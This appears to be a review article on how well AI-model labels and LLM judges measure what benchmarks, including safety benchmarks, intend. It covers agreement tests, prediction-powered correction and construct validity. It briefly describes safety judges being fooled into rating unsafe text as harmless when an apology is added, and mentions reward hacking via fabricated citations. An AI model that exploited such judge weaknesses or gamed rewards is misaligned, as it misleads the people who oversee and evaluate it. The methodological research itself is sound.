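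Rare labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose that three people agree that 5 of 100 requests are unsafe, and a model calls every request safe. The model ties with each person on 95 requests and loses on 5. With an allowance of 0.1, it beats all three people (p = 0.01 for each) and passes, even though it missed all five unsafe requests. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a version that weights the items so that each label counts equally. In that version the model scores 0.5 against each person's 1.0 and fails. The weighted version is probably the better choice for safety benchmarks.

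### A test for annotators who label different items

The original test works only if the same people label every item, or at least many of the same items. Crowd workers often label a few items each, and many datasets do not record who gave which label. In November 2026 a team that included all three researchers who proposed the original test published a replacement. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measures how agreement within a panel changes when a model takes one person's place.

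A computer draws items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for this panel, swaps one human label per item for the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. By default, the model may increase disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, by up to 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. The model passes if the increase stays within the limit in about 95% of the repetitions.

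The limit loosens as people disagree more, so the test is easiest to pass when human labels are least reliable. In simulations, a model that chose labels at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha between people was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test if alpha is under 0.2.

They also simulated a bias shared by people and the model. Each item had one tempting wrong label, and any annotator who made an error chose it half the time. Models less accurate than the people passed in 2% of runs, and more accurate models passed in nearly all of them. When only the people had the bias, the more accurate models passed in 91% of runs, because their correct labels matched fewer of the human labels. The less accurate models still passed in 2% of runs under the new test, but in 18% under the original.

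These results are less reassuring than they look because the simulation has no items that most people get wrong together, and those items matter most for shared error. Its annotators made their errors independently and gave the correct label at least half the time, so the correct label was always the most likely answer. Omar and colleagues state that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

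The real data are more informative, and the models are much newer. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when the best of up to five prompting methods was counted for each combination, though choosing the best of several attempts makes a lucky pass more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. There are signs of progress since 2024. On SummEval, a set of ratings of news summaries, none of the six older models passed the original test unless its prompt included examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without examples, raised the panel's alpha on SummEval from 0.60 to 0.65.

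One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of small photographs of objects and animals, and its answer key does not come from the annotators being tested. The human annotators were 94% accurate on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is the best evidence that passing can indicate correct labels. But people are nearly always right when they name the object in a photograph, and alpha between the human annotators was 0.88.

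The results on safety were much less clear. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations with chatbots, and 123 people rated the safety of every one. Alpha between them was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test. Four models passed with their best prompts: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups. Gemma 3 12B is a small model from March 2025, far less capable than the other three. The test measures how well a model fits a particular set of annotators, and a more capable model does not necessarily fit them better.

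### Human labels as the reference

The main objection to this view is that its tests take human labels as the reference. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect score on their test by copying the human annotators' majority vote. When the annotators all make the same mistake, a model that gives the correct label can only lower its score. In the worked example, A, B and C agreed on a label for eight requests where the model gave a different one. The test counts all eight against the model, even if the model was right every time.

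Supporters reply that the shared judgment of careful people is often the closest thing available to a correct label, since no experiment can reveal whether a chatbot's answer was offensive. Calderon and colleagues recommend expert annotators for this reason, and scoring models and people against known answers where those exist. They also warn that a researcher could help a model pass by choosing weak annotators, and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

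Nakamura and colleagues argue instead that neither people's labels nor models' labels should be treated as final. They recommend that people label a small random sample to improve the codebook, and then review the items on which several models disagree. If some items stay ambiguous, the researcher can report a range. For example, if 30 of 100 texts clearly fit a category, 60 clearly do not and 10 could go either way, the share that fits is between 30% and 40%. This works well for items that divide annotators, but does little for items on which people and models agree on the wrong label, because the models don't disagree on them and so the method doesn't flag them for review.

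The supporters' case holds for a fairly narrow claim. If a builder would have accepted one more person from the same pool, and the people agree reasonably well, there is little reason to refuse a model that passes a properly weighted test. But builders often want a model to label the whole benchmark alone, and both tests compare it with only one annotator at a time. When three people vote, two can overrule the third's habitual errors, but a model that labels alone has no other annotators to outvote it, so its habitual errors end up in the answer key.

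## The view that model labels need an independent human sample

A model can agree well with the other annotators and still distort the figure that a study reports, such as a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers. Economists and statisticians who label text with models worry mainly about that figure, and they treat a model's label as a measurement with error. In their view, a researcher can rely on such labels only after people have independently labelled a sample of the same items, because the sample shows the size and direction of the error.

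Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, make this case for economics. They define a model's error as the gap between its label and the one that the researcher, or a suitable expert, would assign after careful reading with unlimited time and money. They prove that uncorrected model labels are safe to use for every research question only if this error is zero on every item. Knowing that the errors are small is not enough, because small errors can still correlate with what the researcher is studying.

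Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-nano, label the policy topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress under a range of prompts. They then estimated how a bill's topic relates to facts such as its sponsor's party, and the estimates varied widely with the model and the prompt. In a similar test on financial headlines, changing the model or prompt could reverse the estimated link between good news and a company's share returns. Without human labels to check against, a researcher would have little reason to prefer one estimate to another.

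### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose two chatbots each give unsafe answers 20% of the time. A model judge misses a quarter of the first chatbot's unsafe answers, perhaps because that chatbot adds polite warnings to harmful content, and 1% of the second's. If the judge makes no other errors, it labels 97.4% of all the answers correctly. But its labels give unsafe rates of 15% and 19.8%, so the first chatbot looks clearly safer even though the true rates are the same.

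In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the same problem in medicine. A researcher uses 10,000 patient records to test whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, meaning the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7. Three simulated annotators label the records.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Reactions missed with the new drug | Reactions missed with the older drug | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
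|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 15% | 15% | 0.62 |
| Mostly with the new drug | 93.6% | 25% | 1% | 0.37 |
| Mostly with the older drug | 93.8% | 3% | 30% | 1.43 |

Random errors blur the difference between the drugs and pull the estimate towards zero. The two more accurate annotators led to worse estimates, one making the new drug look much safer than it is and the other making it look more dangerous. However, 1.43 is only slightly further from the truth than 0.62, and because Yang and Wang chose the error rates, the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often.

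They also had eight models re-score real essays from a trial of a literacy programme for young pupils. The estimated effect was 0.44 with the original human scores, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) with the models' scores. Because all eight estimates were too low, averaging them would not have recovered the human figure. Correlation with the human scores was not a good guide either, since gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation but gave a smaller effect than Gemma-3-27B.

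Judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions in practice too. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, a DeepSeek model agreed with a human's verdicts on 91.4% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient.

A model annotator can also reach high agreement while missing most of the items a check is meant to catch. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that tests knowledge of English grammar. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. A panel of models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94.9% of pairs, while a single person agreed on only 86.9%. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the person found 47%. The person also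 raised more false alarms, and only 16% of their flags were correct, compared with 29% of the panel's. For a benchmark builder, finding more faulty pairs is usually worth the extra false alarms, because someone can review a false alarm but not a faulty pair that nobody flagged. On a measure that balances the two kinds of mistake, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did about as well as one person but not as well as three.

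Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much error a judge with a given agreement rate can introduce. If the judge agrees with the correct scores on a share r of items, a tested system's overall score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. One system's score could be too high and another's too low, so their ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the true gap exceeds 2(1 − r), or ten percentage points at 95% agreement. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99% on every system.

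Using a model's answers as the key can even reverse a benchmark's ranking. Suppose each question has two options, and every tested system correctly answers all the questions the model got right, plus some it got wrong. Each of those additional correct answers contradicts the key, so the best system comes last. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024 changed substantially.

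### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. The most capable models led to wrong conclusions on about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest on about half.

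Analyses using model labels missed real differences more often than they found false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Careful prompting barely changed this risk. The risk was also unrelated to how well human annotators agreed on a task, so high human agreement does not justify skipping the human sample.

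The 31% figure probably overstates the risk for a typical benchmark comparison. Baumann and colleagues judged conclusions by whether a difference was statistically significant, and the error rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to the threshold, where a few changed labels can change the result. Errors were much less common for large differences. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Better models carried less risk in the study, but none eliminated it. A newer model is also not always a better annotator. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had OpenAI models read baseball fans' comments and predict the rating each fan gave. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 with the same prompt slightly lowered agreement. Of GPT-4.1's large errors, 86% were underestimates.

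Baumann and colleagues also showed that a dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing a suitable model and prompt. By selecting from the combinations they tried, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

High agreement with people does not remove the risk of false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that high agreement can even come with more of them. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent, and fell to the normal rate only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent bias looks more like a real difference when the judge's ratings have little random noise. For labels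 with two categories, a higher kappa reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

Many researchers do not validate model labels. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 85 papers that recommend models for labelling and found that 48 ignored validation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies with model judges used no human experts to validate the judges.

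### Prediction-powered inference

A human sample can do more than reveal the error. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses it to correct the result:

corrected rate = mean model label on all items + (mean human label − mean model label) on the sample

Suppose models label 10,000 chatbot answers and mark 12% of them as unsafe. People then label 500 of the answers, chosen at random, and mark 9% as unsafe. The models marked 13% of the same 500 as unsafe, so they overstated the rate by 4 points on the sample. Subtracting those 4 points from 12% gives a corrected rate of 8%, or about 800 unsafe answers instead of 1,200.

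The researcher could report the human figure of 9% alone, but the models' labels add some information. The models flagged 13% of the sample and 12% of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to include a slightly higher share of unsafe answers than the whole.

The models' labels should get more weight the better they predict people's labels. Suppose that people confirmed 40 of the 65 answers that the models flagged in the sample, and found 5 unsafe answers among the other 435. The corrected rate of 8% then has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for the human sample alone. A refined version of the method adjusts the weight to how well the models' labels predict people's. In this example, that amounts to assuming that 40/65 of all 1,200 flagged answers are unsafe, along with 5/435 of the other 8,800. This gives a rate of 8.4%, with a margin of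 about 1.8 points. Without the models, people would need to label about 1,000 answers to get the same precision.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the congressional bills, which trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and used those to correct estimates from the models' labels. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, but the corrected ones were close to the truth on average and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

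The method corrects the estimated rate but not the individual labels. In the worked example, about 460 of the 1,200 flagged answers are probably safe, but the researcher does not know which. This hardly matters for measuring a chatbot's unsafe rate, but it matters more when the labels serve as a benchmark's answer key, because the key still contains the wrong labels. The benchmark's builder can still correct each tested system's score by comparing its scores under the model labels and the human labels on the sample. Each system needs its own correction because a wrong label can help one system and hurt another.

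### How much human labelling a model can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on any such correction. With a random sample and yes-or-no scores, adding model labels, however many, can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. If the judge agrees with the correct scores no more often than the tested system succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

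On a knowledge test, a judge cannot save more than half of the human labelling when the system being tested outperforms it. This limit may apply more often on safety benchmarks, where success means giving a safe answer. If a chatbot answers safely 98% of the time, a judge must agree with people on more than 98% of answers to save more than half of the human labelling. A judge that makes half as many errors as the chatbot could in principle save three quarters.

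A model judge can agree closely with human annotators without reducing the number of human labels needed. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe and the judge flags a random 1%. Its labels will match human labels on about 98% of answers by chance, and its unsafe rate will be right on average. But its flags don't help identify which answers are unsafe, so just as many human labels are needed.

In experiments with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and other models of that period, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge saved more than half of the human labels only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Those models have been superseded, but the proof does not depend on any particular model. Savings can be larger when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, and somewhat larger when the judge gives probabilities or the researcher samples more cleverly. Arawjo suggests that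 a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

Human labels alone are sometimes the better choice. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Correcting the mixture also controlled false positives, but it raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This result is less favourable to correction than Ludwig and colleagues' result on the bills. That may be partly because a corrected estimate can be right on average but have a margin of error too wide to detect a real difference.

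Adding more models is a poor substitute for the human sample. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that a majority vote among 14 model judges had a worst-case error of 14.8%. Rejecting an answer whenever at least four judges objected cut this to 2.8%, and a correction based on human labels cut it to 1.2%. The human labels took about 200 hours of work, so a benchmark builder who can tolerate an error of 2.8% might reasonably use the four-judge rule without them.

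### Drawing and labelling the sample

The correction works only if the sampled items represent the rest. If people label whatever is convenient, such as short answers in English, the models' error on the sample may differ from their error elsewhere. Arawjo's corrected tests kept false positives at the expected rate when the sample was random, but did worse when it was not. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

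A simple random sample can contain too few of the rare items that matter most. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model judge to help decide whether citations were real or fabricated. The process agreed with blind human labels 96% of the time, but a judge that labelled every citation real could have done as well on that sample. The researchers therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations from four groups, with extra cases of suspected fabrication. When the judge had overruled an automatic checker and labelled a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When the process labelled a citation fabricated, it was right in only 48 of 60. Accuracy was lowest, at 12 of 20, for citations that the checker had passed and the judge had never examined. The researchers then had the judge review those citations.

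The correction still works with oversampling if the selection within each group is random and the researcher weights each group by its true size. In the worked example, people could label 250 answers the models flagged and 250 the models passed. With the same error rates and the same amount of work, the margin would shrink from 1.8 points to about 1.4. *Damage Predicts Recovery* used a similar design, in which a person labelled all 252 answers on which the two judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, and the researchers weighted the two groups by how common they were.

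The sample must also be separate from the items used to improve the prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned its judge prompt with a DeepSeek model on 540 human-labelled items. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.555 on those items but 0.350 on 108 new ones, so checking it only on the tuning items would have greatly overestimated its agreement on new ones. Another judge, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both sets.

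Finally, people need to label the sample without seeing the model's labels. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example see those labels and accept half of the wrong ones. Disagreements fall from 30 to 15, so agreement rises from 94% to 97%. But the correction becomes less accurate, because the measured overstatement falls from 4 points to 2 and the corrected rate comes out at 10% instead of 8%.

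*Tampered ML* (2026) illustrates how much people's judgments can change. Each item pairs the original design of a machine-learning study with a tampered version, and the original is the correct choice. Reviewers who did not know which was which chose the original on 123 of 210 items and the tampered design on 73, and could not decide on 14. They later judged only 17 items invalid and did not reject the other 70 on which their blind choice had not matched the key. They may have recognised a flaw they had missed or deferred to the key. The sample included extra difficult items, so the blind match rate of 59% is lower than it would be for the whole benchmark. If the researchers had recorded only the final verdicts, readers would have seen a 92% acceptance rate but not the earlier mismatches with the key.

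### When the human sample is wrong

The correction moves the models' rate towards the human rate, which helps only if the human labels are better. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, objects that they may not be. People get tired, change their standards as they go, and sometimes share a bias that averaging cannot remove. Some crowd workers even use language models to do the labelling, so the "human" sample may not be independent of the models. If the true unsafe rate in the worked example were 12% and people had overlooked some of the harm, the correction would have made an accurate estimate wrong.

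How well a model's labels agree with human labels also depends on which people a researcher asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a series of model judges with three experts and five crowd workers who had rated the same items. Correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the weakest judge to 0.55 for the strongest, but correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. A researcher who had sampled only crowd workers would have seen almost no difference between the judges.

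Human labels are sometimes too inconsistent to serve as a standard. *VeeReview* (2026) tested an automatic method for checking whether software changes come with matching tests. The method's agreement with adjudicated human labels ranged from 4% to 60% across four kinds of test, below the 80% the researchers had required in advance. But the human raters also disagreed with each other so often that the researchers could not tell how much of the mismatch was due to errors by the method. Some disagreement between raters may not be error at all, since Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that an item can have more than one reasonable rating.

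Hansen proposes a check that needs no human labels. A model labels a text and generates new texts from the label. If the new texts resemble the original, the label has captured something important about it. Preliminary tests confirm that the model can recover a label from a text it has generated, and that different labels lead to clearly different texts. The check seems better suited to labelling the tone of news articles than to labelling safety, since questions about killing a Python process and killing a person closely resemble each other. Hansen acknowledges that the check can fail if the model makes opposite mistakes when labelling and when generating.

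Another response is to estimate the human annotators' errors along with the model's. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this using patterns in who disagrees with whom. The method needs a reasonable number of human annotators. With one expert and one crowd worker, it could barely distinguish their error patterns.

Those who favour a human sample can insist on good labels, even if they cost more. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to poorly instructed crowd workers, whose labels need correcting against better ones. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to label a small sample using a procedure they trust, however expensive. If no such procedure exists, a researcher could define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs, but its meaning would then change with every new model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend studying where experts and models disagree, to work out what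 the label is supposed to mean.

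## The view that agreement cannot establish validity

Correcting a model's labels against a human sample helps only if the human labels capture the right property. Some researchers, borrowing methods from psychological and educational testing, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument. They consider a label, whether from a person or a model, valid only if there is evidence that it captures the property the benchmark is meant to measure, and they count agreement with people as one part of that evidence.

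The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold a strict version of this view, in which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. High agreement guarantees neither condition. Suppose people label 50 of 100 requests as harmful, and all 50 contain violent words, as do two of the harmless requests. A model that flags every request with violent words will agree with the people on 98 requests, for a kappa of 0.96. But it is responding to the words rather than the harm, and the two requests it mislabels are the only ones that could reveal this.

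### Four kinds of evidence

Lists of the evidence for validity vary, but most include content, convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence.

Content evidence shows that the items and labels cover the whole construct and nothing else. HarmBench, which tests whether AI systems refuse harmful requests, may not meet this standard. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 398 of its items, 100 of which ask for copyrighted text. They argue that a system's response to those 100 depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises harm and declines. Even if a judge labelled all 100 responses correctly, the overall score would still mix memorisation with refusal.

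Stewart and colleagues tested this on results from 81 systems. A statistical model that gave each system a single refusal ability had a higher prediction error on withheld results (log-loss 0.322) than one with separate abilities for plain requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and copyright (0.258). Separating plain requests from scenarios still improved prediction slightly after they removed the copyright items. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had graded the responses, so part of the pattern could come from their grading.

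Convergent evidence shows that a measure matches other measures of the same construct. Agreement between a model and human annotators is evidence of this kind, and it is only as good as the human labels. Researchers can also look for convergent evidence between whole benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks of the same concept ranked the models alike. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often did not, and many of the correlations were near zero or negative. This does not show that any particular benchmark is faulty, because the builders may have meant different things by "refusal".

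Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is not simply tracking something else. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the system must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this cannot be determined from the passage. A system might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the answer counts as wrong in both cases.

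The same study gives a reason to worry about model judges. When Desai and colleagues controlled for whether a model judge scored each benchmark, benchmarks that shared a concept no longer ranked models more alike. In a second analysis, which also separated multiple-choice tests from those scored by exact match, a shared concept did make rankings more alike, but only about half as much as a shared format did. Judge-scored benchmarks also have free-form answers in common, so the judges may not be the whole cause.

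Safety judges have failed more direct discriminant checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a judge to mark it harmless. The judge had apparently learned to associate apologies with refusals, and refusals with safety. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

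Predictive evidence shows that a measure forecasts something outside the test. For HarmBench, it would show that systems with high scores also refuse more harmful requests from real users. This kind of evidence can expose a mistake that people and models share. In a study of speed dates by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had read negation as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) attributes the agreement to a shared folk theory.

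### A blind expert's view of human and model labels

Many labels have no later outcome to check them against, so in their study of teachers' messages Liu and colleagues relied on an education specialist's blind judgment. Their codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several. Three trained people and five models labelled 2,560 messages. To compare two sets of codes, A and B, Liu and colleagues divided the number of codes in both sets by the number in either:

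J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a person chose Grading and Unit Planning and a model chose Grading and Tiered Scaffolding, they would share one code out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Raw agreement across all 72 codes would be 97%, because the 69 codes that neither chose also count as agreement.

The average overlap between people was 0.52, measured on 284 messages that more than one person had labelled. The average overlap between people and models was 0.30. All five models would have failed a requirement to agree with people as well as people agree with one another.

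The specialist, who had not worked on the labels, then compared 855 pairs of code sets. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The specialist had a clear preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's set 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%).

| Model | Average overlap with people | Share of clear preferences won against people |
|---|---|---|
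| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |

The three models with the most overlap also did best with the specialist, so agreement was somewhat useful for choosing between models. But it was misleading for comparing models with people.

The even split probably did not result from the specialist choosing at random, because the preferences differed greatly between codes. The specialist preferred the set containing Tiered Scaffolding, which means adapting support to students' levels, 86% of the time when only the person had applied it and 27% of the time when only the model had.

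For several other codes the specialist sided with the models, even though the human coders had agreed with one another fairly well. For English language skills, where the coders' overlap was 0.48, the specialist endorsed the code 61% of the time when only a model had applied it and 30% when only a person had. For planning an entire lesson, where the overlap was 0.50, the figures were 56% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had settled on too narrow an interpretation of these codes.

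That explanation doesn't quite fit. Coders who apply a code too narrowly should be right when they do apply it, yet the specialist rejected most of those uses as well. The specialist also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could be rejected because of the others in its set, and the figures for a typical code are based on only about 18 disputed cases. Liu and colleagues also didn't single out messages on which the coders had agreed. They have good evidence that a model can match trained people it often disagrees with, but weaker evidence that an expert overruled a human consensus.

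Relying on one specialist adds to the uncertainty, because nobody measured how often a second would have made the same choices. Liu and colleagues accept that another specialist might have sided with the coders. One expert is enough to show that a label coders agree on can differ from an expert's, but changing an answer key would require at least two experts.

### Repeatable scores and an outside check

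Model annotators can look dependable because they give nearly the same labels on repeated runs. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares such labels with an outside measure. It uses the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 companies, public bodies, campaign groups and individuals submitted a text and answered a survey. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainable AI. Five separate runs gave almost identical scores, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, where 1 means perfect consistency.

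The table shows how the model's scores correlated with the same participants' survey answers.

| Model's score | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If the scores and the survey measured the same three constructs, correlations between matching topics would be high and the others lower. The matching correlations were all below 0.2, and the model's rights score predicted answers about safety better than its safety score did. The differences were also systematic. Relative to other participants, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less.

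The wording may explain part of the mismatch. The model judged whether the text discussed safety risks, while participants reported how concerned they were. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore rewrote the prompt to ask for a prediction of the survey answers, and added a detailed scale and worked examples. The matching correlations still ranged only from 0.05 to 0.16.

The study does not treat the survey as the truth. A trade association may stress risks in a public document because it wants to appear responsible, and survey answers have distortions of their own. The model may have measured the texts' emphasis quite well. The study also has no scores from human readers, who might have done no better at guessing the survey answers from the texts. It is therefore weak evidence that models are poor annotators, but much better evidence that repeated runs cannot reveal which construct a model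 has measured, since all five runs shared whatever interpretation the model had adopted.

### The expected label without the concept

A model can also match trained annotators by relying on a surface feature that usually accompanies the construct. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who trained models including BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The models learned to predict that it did when the sentences shared most of their words. On test cases where this rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

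Pita therefore calls for evidence about how a model reaches a label, which the psychologist Samuel Messick called the substantive aspect of validity. The proposed method splits a construct into yes-or-no questions based on the theory of that construct. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers into a label.

Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, applied the method to AMALIA, a small model that Portugal released in July 2026. The task was to decide whether 748 Reddit comments, translated into European Portuguese, expressed a moral concern with authority. Merely mentioning a president does not count. The rule was:

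authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

D means that the comment refers to an authority or the social order. A₁ means that it takes a stance on obedience or order, A₂ means that it judges how someone uses power or whether they are fit to hold it, and A₃ means that it takes a position on hierarchy, tradition or order as values.

Pita compared the original human labels with the labels from one overall prompt and with those from the separate questions. The comparisons use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses.

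| Model | Language of instructions | One overall prompt | Separate questions and rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions and the overall prompt, AMALIA scored within six points of models eight to thirteen times its size. When it had to apply the definition piece by piece, its score fell by half. GPT-OSS-120B's score barely changed, so the definition can reproduce the human labels when applied this way. Pita concludes that AMALIA often reached the expected label by a shortcut.

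AMALIA's errors support the same conclusion. With the overall prompt in Portuguese, it wrongly flagged 46 comments that the human annotators had unanimously rejected. A panel of Claude Fable 5 readers attributed 36 of these errors to superficial cues, such as general moral outrage or the presence of a powerful figure.

The gap alone does not prove that AMALIA was using shortcuts. It answered yes to D for only 18% of comments, although about half expressed the construct, so much of the gap may come from one question that a small model handles badly. Pita had refined the questions on larger models and did not adapt them to AMALIA. A person might also recognise a judgment about authority and still do poorly on a list of abstract questions. Pita acknowledges that the absence of a gap would not rule out shortcuts either, because a model that can apply the definition step by step might still take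 a shortcut when given the overall prompt. The analysis of mistakes is more direct evidence, but it covers few comments and relies on another model's reading.

Safety benchmarks allow a simpler test. XSTest includes harmless questions that use violent words, such as how to kill a Python process, and a model annotator that relies on the wording will mislabel them. Such items can detect only the shortcuts that their writers anticipated.

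### What researchers usually check

Most researchers who validate a language model's measurements collect only convergent evidence. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed eight leading journals and found 27 papers that had used a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of which involved labelling text. For 39 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with a reference they treated as a gold standard, usually human labels. They reported no validation for 8 tasks, and only one kind for 28 of the other 42.

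The researchers also often skipped the earlier step of defining the concept to be labelled. For 29 of the 50 tasks, they only named it in a word or short phrase. One team asked a model whether posts were "offensive" without saying what would count. Some of the comparisons with human annotators were also limited. One covered 50 posts out of 68,000, and for six tasks nobody reported how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

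Chehbouni and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in research on model judges. Researchers have studied the judges' consistency at length and have defended the judges' validity mostly by correlating their scores with human scores. They have paid much less attention to whether a judge covers the whole construct or distinguishes between criteria.

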